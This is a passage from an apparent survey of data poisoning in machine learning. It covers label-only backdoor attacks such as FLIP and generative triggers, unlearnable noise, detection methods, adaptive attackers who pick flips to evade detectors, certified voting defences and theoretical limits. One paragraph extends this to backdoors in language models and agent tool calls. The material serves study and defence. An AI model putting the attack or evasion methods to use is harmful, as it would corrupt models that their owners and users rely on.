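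An attacker doesn't always need to know the exact detector. The regression attack used one general measure of suspicion and got past several defences, because they all look for examples that fit the model badly or have unusual gradients. DUTI, which relies on trusted examples, held up better. On Enron, however, attacks designed without accounting for one of the five filters lost much of their effect. A defender therefore gains more from checks that rest on different assumptions than from several versions of the same check.

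To avoid detection, an attacker must also accept less damage per example, use more examples or know more about the victim. A filter can therefore be useful even if it never catches a determined attacker, as in Frederickson and colleagues' artificial example. How far a defender can guarantee to limit an attack in this way is a separate question.

Detection rates measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector probably overstate how well it would catch attackers who know about it. This applies to many of the high scores in the previous section, such as those for chosen label flips, which weren't designed to evade a check on neighbours' labels. However, someone who poisons a published dataset can't change the poison later, while the defender can run new checks on the same data years afterwards.

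## When are flipped labels hard to detect, and faint changes easy?

A truck labelled as a deer looks wrong to anyone who checks, while noise of 8 brightness levels is hard to see even for someone looking for it. But detectors sometimes find flipped labels harder to detect than faint noise. A detector that relies on a model trained on flipped labels can do little better than guess which labels are wrong, and some faint noise is so regular that even the simplest classifier can detect it.

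### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

FLIP plants a backdoor, a learned link between a trigger and a label, by changing only the labels of training images. None of the images needs to contain the trigger. Jha, Hayase and Oh designed the attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* for an attacker such as a group of crowd workers, who label a company's images but can't alter them.

The attacker first trains an "expert" model on an ordinary backdoored dataset, with triggers added and labels changed, and records its parameters along the way. The attacker then looks for labels on the untouched images that would move a model's parameters in the same way. If the expert goes from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$ in one training step, and a step from $\theta_k$ on the untouched images with the new labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$, the attacker minimises

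$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

This measure is 0 if the two steps are identical and 1 if the second step has zero length. The labels at this stage are soft, so an image can count as 70% truck and 30% deer. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class and flips their labels to that class.

The logistic regression example from earlier suggests how labels alone can do this. Flipping a label adds the input to that example's gradient or subtracts it. Suppose the trigger is a faint wave pattern, and 5,000 truck photos are scored by how much they resemble it, with a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker relabels 1,500 random trucks as deer, their scores mostly cancel and typically add up to less than 40. If the attacker relabels the 1,500 trucks that most resemble the wave, the total is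 about 1,740. Training then links the wave to deer, although no photo contains it. Jha and colleagues tried choosing images by their overlap with the trigger, but FLIP worked better, so FLIP must use more than resemblance.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Success here means that the model classifies a truck with the trigger as a deer.

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy, wave trigger | Success, wave trigger | Success, patches in four corners | Success, three changed pixels |
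| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The three-pixel trigger probably did badly because ordinary photos contain little that resembles it.

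Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 3% of labels flipped. The wave trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. The attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time with a patch in one corner instead of four.

### Triggers that the images already contain

A three-point loss in accuracy could alert a defender who knows what to expect. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this loss to the features that the relabeled images share. If the attacker relabels images with a certain background, the model will also mislabel clean test images with that background. Such images are about as common in the test set as the relabeled images are in the training set. To lose less accuracy, the attacker needs a feature that is rare but easy to learn from a few examples.

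Xu and colleagues find a feature to use as the trigger by training a generator that can redraw any image with or without it. A second network penalises results that don't look like real images, so the feature has to already occur in the data. A third is trained to tell the two versions apart, which makes the feature distinctive. The networks also receive each image's true class, to keep the feature unrelated to the class. The attacker relabels the training images that show the feature most clearly, and later uses the generator to add it to any picture. The attacker has to feed the model a redrawn image, so a simple sticker won't work.

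With 0.5% of labels flipped, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average across six datasets and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points, about what the explanation predicts. An earlier attack that flipped 10% of labels succeeded 50.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, the new attack succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for FLIP. Xu and colleagues also found FLIP very sensitive to whether the victim uses the same type of network as the attacker, but Jha and colleagues report that it works well even when the network types differ.

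The new attack succeeded every time against six of nine published backdoor defences. Only one defence brought the success rate below 70%. It tests whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are scaled, and it cut the rate to 24%. Five training methods meant to tolerate wrong labels left the success rate at 100% on CIFAR-10, probably because they are designed for random mistakes and these flips follow a pattern.

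Label cleaning also failed when Xu and colleagues used the software for Confident Learning, which looks for labels to which a model assigns low probability. The model had learned the feature that predicts the flipped labels, so it assigned them at least as high a probability as the correct ones.

### Why fitting wrong labels hides them

A failure like this could come from the check or from the model that computes the image features it uses. To distinguish the two, Dey and Islam ran the same checks on the same flipped labels and changed only the network that computed the features. They used a ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels, another trained on correct labels, and two sizes of DINOv2, a public network trained on web images without labels.

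The table includes average precision, roughly the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would give 0.03 here. In each pair, the first figure is for the attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, and the second is for the attack meant to get dogs classified as cats.

| Source of the features | Neighbour check, AUROC on dogs | Neighbour check, average precision | Class-centre score, average precision |
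| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32, flipped labels | 0.546 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller | 0.967 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | – | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

On the dog attack, the neighbour check went from near guessing to almost perfect, although the check itself didn't change. The last row shows that a network trained with labels can give good features for this check. The features became useless only when the network had fitted the wrong labels. The last row isn't a usable defence, because a defender who had the correct labels would have nothing to look for.

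A flipped label is harder to detect once a network has fitted it. The network's last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space, so to fit a dog labelled as a cat, the earlier layers have to move the picture to the cat side, where its neighbours are mostly cats. If 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label before the move and only 4 do afterwards, its suspicion score (the fraction of neighbours with a different label) falls from 0.85 to 0.2. A network that never has to fit the label leaves the picture among the dogs, where the "cat" label is easy to detect.

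Slightly more of the evidence remained in the training loss, which had an average precision of 0.10 on the dog attack, twice that of the neighbour check on the same network. Dey and Islam attribute this to the network changing its features to fit the labels.

Features from an outside network don't help every detector, though. Activation clustering looks for a separate group within a class and doesn't check whether the labels fit. On the dog attack, its AUROC within the target class was 0.903 with the poisoned network's features but only 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned network grouped the flipped images together because it had learned the backdoor, which DINOv2 had not.

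### The cost of cleaning the data

Dey and Islam then deleted suspicious images and retrained. They compared SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues had found effective against FLIP, with the class-centre score on DINOv2 features. When using the class-centre score, they deleted as many images as scored above 0.5 on the neighbour check. A defender can compute this count without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. The figures are averages of three runs.

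| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, class-centre score | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, class-centre score | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

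The class-centre score was also faster to compute. Running all the images through DINOv2 took 8% as long as training the model once. SPECTRE requires a model already trained on the suspect data, so a defender who uses it has to train twice.

SPECTRE did worse partly because it had to search every class. If the defender knows the target class, SPECTRE can catch 83% of the dog flips while discarding 1,739 clean images. The class-centre score discarded 2,082 clean images to catch 90%.

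The attack on trucks stopped working, but about a quarter of the attack on dogs survived. About a quarter also survived for cars classified as trucks (24.6%) and cats classified as dogs (24.4%). Some of this is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels classifies 6% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

To see why the pairs differ, Dey and Islam counted how many images of the first class an attacker could relabel as the second without any of them scoring above 0.5 on the neighbour check. The count was 0 for trucks relabelled as deer, 72 for cars as trucks, 82 for cats as dogs and 265 for dogs as cats. When two classes look nothing alike, an attacker has no inconspicuous flips. The surviving success rate was almost the same for the three pairs with higher counts, so the count doesn't predict how successful the remaining attack will be. Of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs, 29 have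 a count of zero, but the researchers attacked only one of those.

### Why a better detection score may not give a safer model

The detector with the highest AUROC may not remove the most flipped images, because AUROC covers the whole ranking and a defender deletes only the top of it. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 images have flipped labels. One detector ranks 5% of the clean images above all the flipped ones and the remaining clean images below them. Another puts 90% of the flipped images at the top and scatters the remaining flipped images at random among the clean ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the defender deletes the 2,728 most suspicious images, the first detector removes about 300 flipped images and the second about 1,350.

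Something similar happened on the dog attack, where each detector deleted 2,728 images.

| Detector on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success rate after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour check, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Class-centre score | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

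The detector with the lowest AUROC left by far the safest model. Average precision was a better guide because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Dey and Islam argue that it can mislead too, since the weighted neighbour check beat the plain one on both measures but left more of the attack in place. However, the three-point gap between those checks is little more than the variation between their training runs. The 42-point gap between Confident Learning and the class-centre score is much stronger evidence.

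The ranking of detectors changed again when the attacker knew about them. Dey and Islam let the attacker compute the defender's scores and choose only flips that scored below a limit. When the attacker evaded the class-centre score on the dog attack, that score caught 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour check caught 58.5% of them. The neighbour check was also harder to evade. Under the same limit, the attacker could make 579 flips while evading the class-centre score but only 5 while evading the neighbour check.

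Evasion made the attack much weaker. The evasive flips on dogs succeeded less than 30% of the time even when the defender deleted nothing, and deletion lowered that by only 4 to 5 points. Catching 45% of the flips instead of 28% made no reliable difference to the retrained model. On trucks, even a loose limit on the neighbour score cut the attack's success from 99.9% to 1.7%. An attacker who also redesigned the labels to suit the limit might do better, since this one only chose which flips to use.

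All of these results come from CIFAR-10, one type of network, one working trigger and one poison rate. Dey and Islam consider their choice of DINOv2 the most important limitation. DINOv2 never used the dataset's labels, but it had learned from web images much like those in CIFAR-10, and its features correctly classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours. Its features might not place similar medical scans or satellite pictures close together, which would leave the checks with little useful information. The researchers also tested only the deletion of suspicious examples. Correcting the labels or giving those examples less weight in training might preserve more data.

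### Faint noise that a linear model can read

A linear model can identify an image's class using only the unlearnable noise added to it. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022), linear models fitted 91.5% to 100% of the labels from the noise, depending on the attack, compared with 49.9% from clean CIFAR-10 images. None of the attacks had been designed to make this possible.

The researchers then generated random noise that a linear model could separate by class. They did not optimise it against any network, but it ruined training as thoroughly as the earlier attacks did. Generating it for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours.

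Noise can be too faint to see and still easy for a model to classify. Suppose all images in a class carry the same random pattern, which raises or lowers each of 3,072 colour values by 8 levels, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear model can use the pattern as its weights for that class. The noise then adds $3072 \times 0.031^2$, or about 3, to the score of the right class. The picture adds only about 0.9 in either direction, because its values are unrelated to the pattern's signs and their contributions mostly cancel. The model can use noise that a person can't see because it adds up all 3,072 small changes, while a person judges each one against its surroundings.

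Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that such a dataset is almost certain to be linearly separable if its images have enough pixels, meaning a linear model can fit every label. On CIFAR-10, a model with these weights and no training classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly.

They also varied the strength of the noise. A linear model fitted 46.5% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10. When error-minimising noise changed each colour value by at most one level, it fitted 76.6%, which is above the 70% threshold they use to call a dataset poisoned. With changes of up to two levels, it fitted 93.2%. The test can therefore detect noise that is too faint for people to see.

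When every image in a class has the same noise, averaging the images can make the noise visible to a person, because it blurs everything except the shared pattern. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) point this out in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* They also trained a linear model on the suspect images, then removed from each image the directions that the model relied on. For error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 14.5% to 90.0%, close to the 90.2% reached when clean data was treated the same way.

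Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, designed noise using only a linear classifier. The noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 12.8% and took 41 seconds to compute, compared with 15 hours for the robust noise described earlier. They suggest that unlearnable noise works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. To test this, they measured how far accuracy fell under a simple evasion attack that works best on nearly linear models. When half the training images had their noise, a one-level attack lowered the model's accuracy by 44 points, compared with 28 for a model trained on only the clean half. All eight kinds of noise they tested increased the damage from such attacks. This evidence is indirect, because a network can become easier to fool for other reasons.

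If the noise does its damage by being easy to learn, an attacker can't easily hide it without weakening it. When Zhu, Yu and Gao ran their test with strong random cropping and colour changes, a two-layer network could fit only about 27% of the labels, whether or not the images had error-minimising noise. These changes hid the noise from the test, but they also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images from 10% to 76%. A defender should therefore run the test without the cropping and colour changes, but use them in training.

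### Noise that a linear model can't read

However, noise doesn't have to be linearly separable to lower a model's accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, in which each value is computed from nearby values by a rule specific to the class. A linear model fitted 39.6% of the labels from this noise alone, compared with 53.9% from clean images. The noise still lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%.

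A linear model has one weight for each pixel position, but this noise marks each class by the relation between neighbouring pixels, which can stay the same while the pixel values vary from image to image. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere and can pick up that relation. Two layers are enough to separate the classes, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective noise has to be simple but not necessarily linear. Removing the linear model's directions left accuracy on this data at 13.0%, about the same as before.

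Whether robust noise is another exception depends on whether the model is fitted to the noise alone or to images with the noise added. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the noise alone perfectly separable, while Zhu, Yu and Gao fitted only 78% of the labels from images with the noise added. The second figure is the relevant one for a defender, who has only the images. On CIFAR-100, a linear model fitted only 40% of the labels in data with robust noise, compared with 32% in clean data, but a two-layer network fitted 90%, compared with 27% in clean data.

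The brightness test described earlier also catches autoregressive noise. After Zhu, Yu and Gao made the images much brighter or darker, a network still recognised 91% to 99.8% of those with the noise.

Designers of such noise have begun trying to make it harder to detect. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists one such method, ARMOR, and a detector that reverse-engineers and undoes noise made by filtering the images.

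### Finding perturbed images in a mixed dataset

Tests on a whole dataset can't identify which images to remove, and they weaken when many of the images are clean. In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) look for individual perturbed images by how quickly a network learns them. They train a network briefly on a random half of the data and test it on the other half. The network has learned the added noise but not much about the pictures, so it tends to classify perturbed images correctly and clean ones incorrectly.

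If the network gets an image wrong, the method treats that image as probably clean and gives it a new label, changing "dog" to "clean dog", for example. In the next round, the network trains on both kinds of label and learns to tell clean dogs from perturbed ones. The process repeats until few images change category.

The table shows the error rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over the two kinds of mistake (missing a perturbed image and flagging a clean one). Random guessing would give 50%.

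| Type of noise | 20% of images perturbed | 40% of images perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One changed pixel per image | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| Error-minimising | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| Random linearly separable | 40.0% | 13.7% |
| Robust | 46.2% | 13.3% |
| Autoregressive | 49.0% | 41.5% |

The method works when the network is trained on enough perturbed images to learn the noise early. When 20% of the images were perturbed, it performed close to chance on robust and autoregressive noise. The vote among neighbours, which worked well against feature collision, did even worse, with errors of 38% to 50% at the same rate.

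Failing to detect the noise matters less in such mixtures, because a model can still learn from the clean images. Liu and colleagues found that the perturbed images didn't interfere with this learning, because clean and perturbed images changed the network's parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 80% of the images were perturbed, and at that level a test of the whole dataset would reveal most kinds of noise.

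## What limits the damage when poison is not detected?

Some poisoned datasets look exactly like unpoisoned ones, so no detector can classify every dataset correctly. A defender can still limit the damage by training in a way that keeps a small amount of poison from changing the model's answers.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to predict "cat". Someone could also collect such a dataset honestly, by photographing cats in hats. A detector that uses only the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

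Some triggers work without poisoned data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label it "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and that an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Adaptive attacks have already weakened detectors that rely on poisoned and clean examples being separate in feature space. A hat used as the trigger evades detectors that rely on the trigger being small or simple.

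Khaddaj and colleagues' detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. If the assumption fails, some natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's first. To measure strength directly for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, but their practical detector uses an approximation that takes less computation.

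### Poison that changes only how features combine

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, attacked image-generating models by changing how often two features occur together in the training data, but not how often each occurs. In one dataset of celebrity photos, 42% of the people were labelled male and 45% had high cheekbones. The attacker replaced men without high cheekbones with women without them, and replaced the same number of women with high cheekbones with men who had them. Both overall percentages stayed the same, but the share of men who had high cheekbones rose from about 31% to 100%.

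Every replacement was a genuine photo, so checking images one at a time would not reveal the poisoning. Counting each feature separately wouldn't help either. The defender has to count pairs of features (780 pairs for 40 features) and compare the counts with trustworthy figures for the clean data. The attacker can also choose features that nobody has labelled.

Mohus and colleagues trained two types of image generator on photos of faces, and also trained one of them on photos of food. The poisoned generators reproduced the shift in how often the features appeared together in all six combinations of generator and feature pair. Image quality and the frequency of each feature stayed about the same. The cheekbone example is an extreme case, because the attacker replaced 58% of the training photos. With less poison, the effect shrank roughly in proportion.

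*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) derives detection guarantees for attacks that succeed. The guarantees depend on assumptions, including that the order of the clean examples carries no information. A defender who can't rely on such assumptions needs protection that works while the poison is still in the data.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

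Suppose 100 models classify a picture, and 70 vote "dog" and 30 vote "cat". An attacker who changes 19 votes from "dog" to "cat" gets 51 to 49, and the answer is still "dog". With 20 changed votes the result is a tie. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers, the number of changes the vote can survive is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

or one less if the difference is even and the tie-break rule favours the runner-up. This number is the picture's certificate. It holds for any attack, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence, because the calculation already assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model.

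The defender doesn't need clean data to compute the certificate. If the models vote 70 to 30 for "dog" after training on data with at most 19 added or removed examples, the majority would also have voted "dog" after training on the clean data. That answer could still be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that the poison didn't change it.

For the guarantee to hold, the part an example goes to must depend only on the example itself. Otherwise, an attacker could reshuffle the whole dataset by adding one picture. Levine and Feizi assign each picture to a part by the sum of its pixel values. Altering a picture can therefore move it to another part and affect two models, so it counts as two changes.

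If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can trust the images. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels. Only the labels have to be split among the models, so a label flip affects one vote. The table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified, along with accuracy on unpoisoned data.

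| Dataset | Models | Added or removed examples | Accuracy | Label flips | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 485 | 95.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 124 | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | – | 44.5% | 392 | 89.0% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 25 | 97.1% |
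| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 50 | 96.8% |

The protection against general poisoning on CIFAR-10 is weak and lowers accuracy. Each of the 50 models sees only 1,000 images, and their vote reaches 70% accuracy, compared with 92% to 95% for the ordinary networks in earlier sections. The certificate also covers only nine changes, which is fewer than most attacks use. Narcissus altered 25 images, which counts as 50 changes. That attack might still fail against the vote, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

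Adding models leaves each one with less data, so each makes more mistakes and the vote gets closer. But using fewer models lowers the maximum number of changes the vote can be certified to withstand, which is 25 for 50 models.

The trade-off is much better against label flips. With 1,000 models, each gets only 50 labels, but good features let it learn a lot from them. On the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version reached 95.5% accuracy and certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Those two digits probably form such distinct groups that the labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

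*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models without any poisoned data. The defender has to compute the certificate for the picture with the trigger, where the vote may be closer than on the original.

### Newer certificates based on voting

Several later papers refine the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the method to data in which examples are linked, as people are in a social network. One changed link can affect several models. If it can affect up to three, a result that survives 19 changed votes is safe against only six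 such links.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It distinguishes between an attacker who wants any change in the text and one who wants a particular harmful output, which takes more poison. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 55 votes for A, 35 for B and 10 for C. Switching 11 votes from A to B is enough to change the output. To make C win, the attacker has to switch 24 votes, 22 from A and 2 from B, so that C has 34 votes and the others have 33 each.

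Ghitu and Wicker certified some of the tool calls an AI agent makes, such as a command to transfer money, against an attacker who changes up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on people's preferences between answers, they could guarantee that no token would change over stretches of eight tokens. Voting among models also protected against actual backdoor attacks, reducing their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every model in the vote has to run for every token the system writes. Retraining only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

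### Voting over random label flips

Randomised smoothing protects against label flips by adding many random flips of its own. In principle, the defender trains a classifier on every labelling of the training data that random flips could produce, and records each classifier's answer for one input. The final answer is the majority vote, with each labelling weighted by its probability when each label is flipped with probability $q$. If an attacker has already flipped $r$ labels, the same labellings are possible and only their probabilities change, so the final answer stays the same if the majority was large enough.

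Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, show that the answer can't change as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

where $p$ is the winning answer's share of the weighted vote. With $q = 0.4$ and $p = 0.99$, this guarantees the answer against 19 flips. With $q = 0.1$ and the same $p$, it doesn't guarantee it against even one. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the classifiers less accurate and the vote closer. (Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter formula that certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer to compute.)

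At low noise levels, a useful certificate requires $p$ to be extremely close to 1. To certify 19 flips at $q = 0.1$, the losing answer's share must be less than 1 in $10^{29}$, which is too small to measure by training classifiers and counting their answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a bound on $p$ directly in about the time an ordinary prediction takes.

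For a model trained without a defense on 1,800 images of dogs and fish, flipping at most 23 training labels was enough to change the answer on any one of more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier was correct on 81.3% of the test images with a certificate, meaning a guarantee that 23 flips could not change the answer. On the digits 1 and 7, smoothing lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.1% to 94.5%. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 175 flips for half of the test images, compared with 392 flips for the voting method with 1,000 models.

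These figures assume that the attacker can use all the flips against a single test image, then choose new flips for the next. An attacker with one poisoned dataset has to fool many inputs with the same flips, so overall accuracy should fall less than the certificates imply. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that guarantees for single inputs matter most in decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole.

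### Certificates for ordinary training

Both kinds of voting change how the victim trains, whereas *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* keeps training the same and computes the exact damage that the best possible attack could do. It writes every training step into one large optimisation problem, with the attacker's possible changes as variables, and solves for the worst result. This takes so much computation that the method has worked only on small linear models.

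Earlier methods by the same group scale better. At each training step, they compute a range that contains every parameter value the attacker could have caused. These ranges are wider than necessary and can grow until the guarantee is useless. Each of these certificates applies only to one random starting point and one order of the training data.

### A ceiling on overall error

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attack could do to a model's overall accuracy. The defender removes outliers and then trains a linear support vector machine on the remaining data. The filter limits the damage even when it misses the poison, because it restricts where the attacker can place poisoned points.

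If the attacker adds poison equal to a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean data, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \Big]$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean data and $F$ contains every example that the filter would accept. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example in $F$. With 30% poison, its total is at most $0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. Training looks for the lowest total, so the model it finds can't have a higher one, whatever the attacker adds. In this kind of model every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.08 means at most 8% errors.

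The bound is approximate. It assumes that errors are about as common on new data as on the clean training data, and that the filter removes nothing important.

With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues obtained upper limits on the error rate of 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and 10% for the dog and fish images. The strongest attack they tried caused an error rate of only 4%. Without poison, the error rate was about 1% on both datasets, so the defence reduced accuracy very little. But the filter used the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows.

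When the filter calculated the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish, because the attacker had moved the centres and so shifted the region the filter accepted. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were safe. The later attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang raised the error on the same digits far less at the same poison rate, so the damage seems to depend a lot on the details of the filter and the attack.

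A model trained on film reviews was much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised its error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. Because the calculation requires clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing a defence before use rather than as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### How much poison any defence can survive

Kearns and Li also found a limit on malicious noise that applies to every learning algorithm. Let $\eta$ be the adversary's chance of supplying each example. A learner that has to keep its error below $e$ on every possible problem can't do so if

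$$\eta \ge \frac{e}{1+e}$$

For an error below 10%, the adversary must control less than 9.1% of the examples. For an error below 1%, the limit is 0.99%.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof. It uses a problem with only two inputs, a common one and a rare one that makes up a share $e$ of the data. The learner knows the right label for the common input but has to learn the label for the rare one. With probability $\eta$, the adversary chooses the example and shows the rare input with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees the rare input with its correct label at a rate of $(1-\eta)e$ and with the wrong label at a rate of $\eta$. When $\eta = e/(1+e)$, these rates are equal and the data look the same whichever label is correct. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of $e$. The cats in hats pose the same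 problem, because two explanations fit the same data.

If the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, learning is possible as long as the selection rate is below one half, as with the random flips described earlier. The random selection matters because an attacker who can choose which labels to flip can make the rare input ambiguous by flipping only half of its labels, which is 5% of all labels if that input makes up 10% of the data.

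*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that an attacker can do more damage when the learner chooses from a richer set of rules. It proves that targeted poison can add an error of at least $\sqrt{d\eta}/16$ in the worst case, where $d$ measures that richness and $\eta$ is the share of the data the attacker can change. With $d = 100$ and 0.1% poison, this is about 2 percentage points. Because of the square root, cutting the poison to a quarter only halves this bound.

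Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate, which depends on how hard the task is (*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*). They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. If $n$ is 1,000, the limit for a training set of 50,000 would be about 50 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor that the conjecture leaves open.

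The reasoning starts with two possible sources of data that call for different answers but differ in only, say, 1% of examples. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing 1% of the training set. The fewer examples the learner needs to tell the sources apart, the more the attacker has to change to hide the difference. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems, including one in which each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, but not in general.

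If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender who splits the data into $N/n$ parts gives each model just enough examples to learn from, and the attacker has to change a fixed share of the votes. The way to improve the defence is then to find models that learn from less data.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on more varied random alterations of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the vote tolerated about twice as much poison. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as much, and the vote tolerated more than three times as much poison. The large certificates against label flips fit the same pattern, because models that already have good features need few labels.

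The conjecture is about an attacker who targets one input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overstate the threat from indiscriminate attacks, because the poison needed to change one prediction may not help change another.

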